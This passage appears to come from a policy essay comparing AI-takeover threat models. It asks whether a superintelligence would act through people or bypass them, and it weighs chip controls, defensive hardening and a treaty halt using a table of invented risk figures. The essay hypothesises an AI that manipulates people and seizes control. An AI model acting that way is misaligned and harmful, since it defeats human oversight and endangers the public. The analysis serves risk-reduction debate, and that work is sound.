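The camps agree more about chips than their arguments suggest. Buterin's switch and the draft treaty both need governments to know where the powerful chips are and to be able to stop them. Buterin would have governments keep that power in reserve for a crisis, while the treaty would have them use it now. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but would oppose licenses for every new model. They also write that transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers have support on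 both sides, but that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these.

### If each camp changed its mind about the route

If an advocate who expects a limited AI to work through people became convinced that it could bypass them, biosecurity would rise from last to first among the advocate's priorities, and institutions would fall from first to seventh. The advocate would still put hardening first but would fund almost entirely different measures.

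A skeptic who expects a superintelligence to bypass people, and then decides that it would need their help, changes their priorities much less. Decision chokepoints rise from sixth to fourth and biosecurity falls from fifth to ninth. Halting, alignment and compute controls stay at the top, because needing people's help would do little to limit an AI that can persuade almost anyone.

The free-choice and two-stage models show why. The advocate's figures below are the invented ones used earlier. The skeptic thinks a superintelligence would succeed 90% of the time by either route, and that hardening would lower each rate only to 80%. A halt has a 50% chance of preventing the dangerous AI from existing.

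| Who is judging | View of the route | Risk with no action | With both kinds of hardening | With a halt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | AI can choose either route | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Advocate | AI needs both stages | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Skeptic | AI can choose either route | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Skeptic | AI needs both stages | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The advocate prefers hardening and the skeptic prefers a halt, whichever route to takeover they think is likely. Evidence about how well defenses work against very capable systems should therefore help settle the dispute more than evidence about the route.

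The skeptic's preference also depends on a halt being politically possible. A halt beats hardening if its chance of working is above about 11% when the AI can choose its route, or 21% when the AI needs both stages. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence but thinks a treaty is hopeless should work on hardening, even if they expect little from it.

### Does hardening drain effort from prevention?

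Some skeptics worry that air filters will take money and attention away from a treaty or from alignment. A government that has announced a billion-dollar defense program may think it has dealt with the problem. AI companies could also cite their grants for such defenses to argue against proposed restrictions.

Kapoor and Narayanan have the opposite worry, that a government bad at ordinary policymaking will be tempted by restriction and leave the slower work of resilience undone. A president can restrict a few companies with an order, while resilience needs new laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies.

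The two efforts mostly use different people. A ventilation engineer wouldn't otherwise be doing alignment research, and a hospital's security staff wouldn't be negotiating a treaty. Political attention is harder to share, because a legislature may pass only one large AI bill in a session.

The better hardening works, the more it can reduce a halt's chance of success and still lower the overall risk. In the skeptic's least favorable case, where the AI can choose its route, adding hardening to a halt lowers the risk unless it cuts the halt's chance of success from 50% to below about 44%. A biosecurity program that few voters notice probably wouldn't cut it that much, but a defense program that a government adopted as its reason for refusing a treaty easily could.
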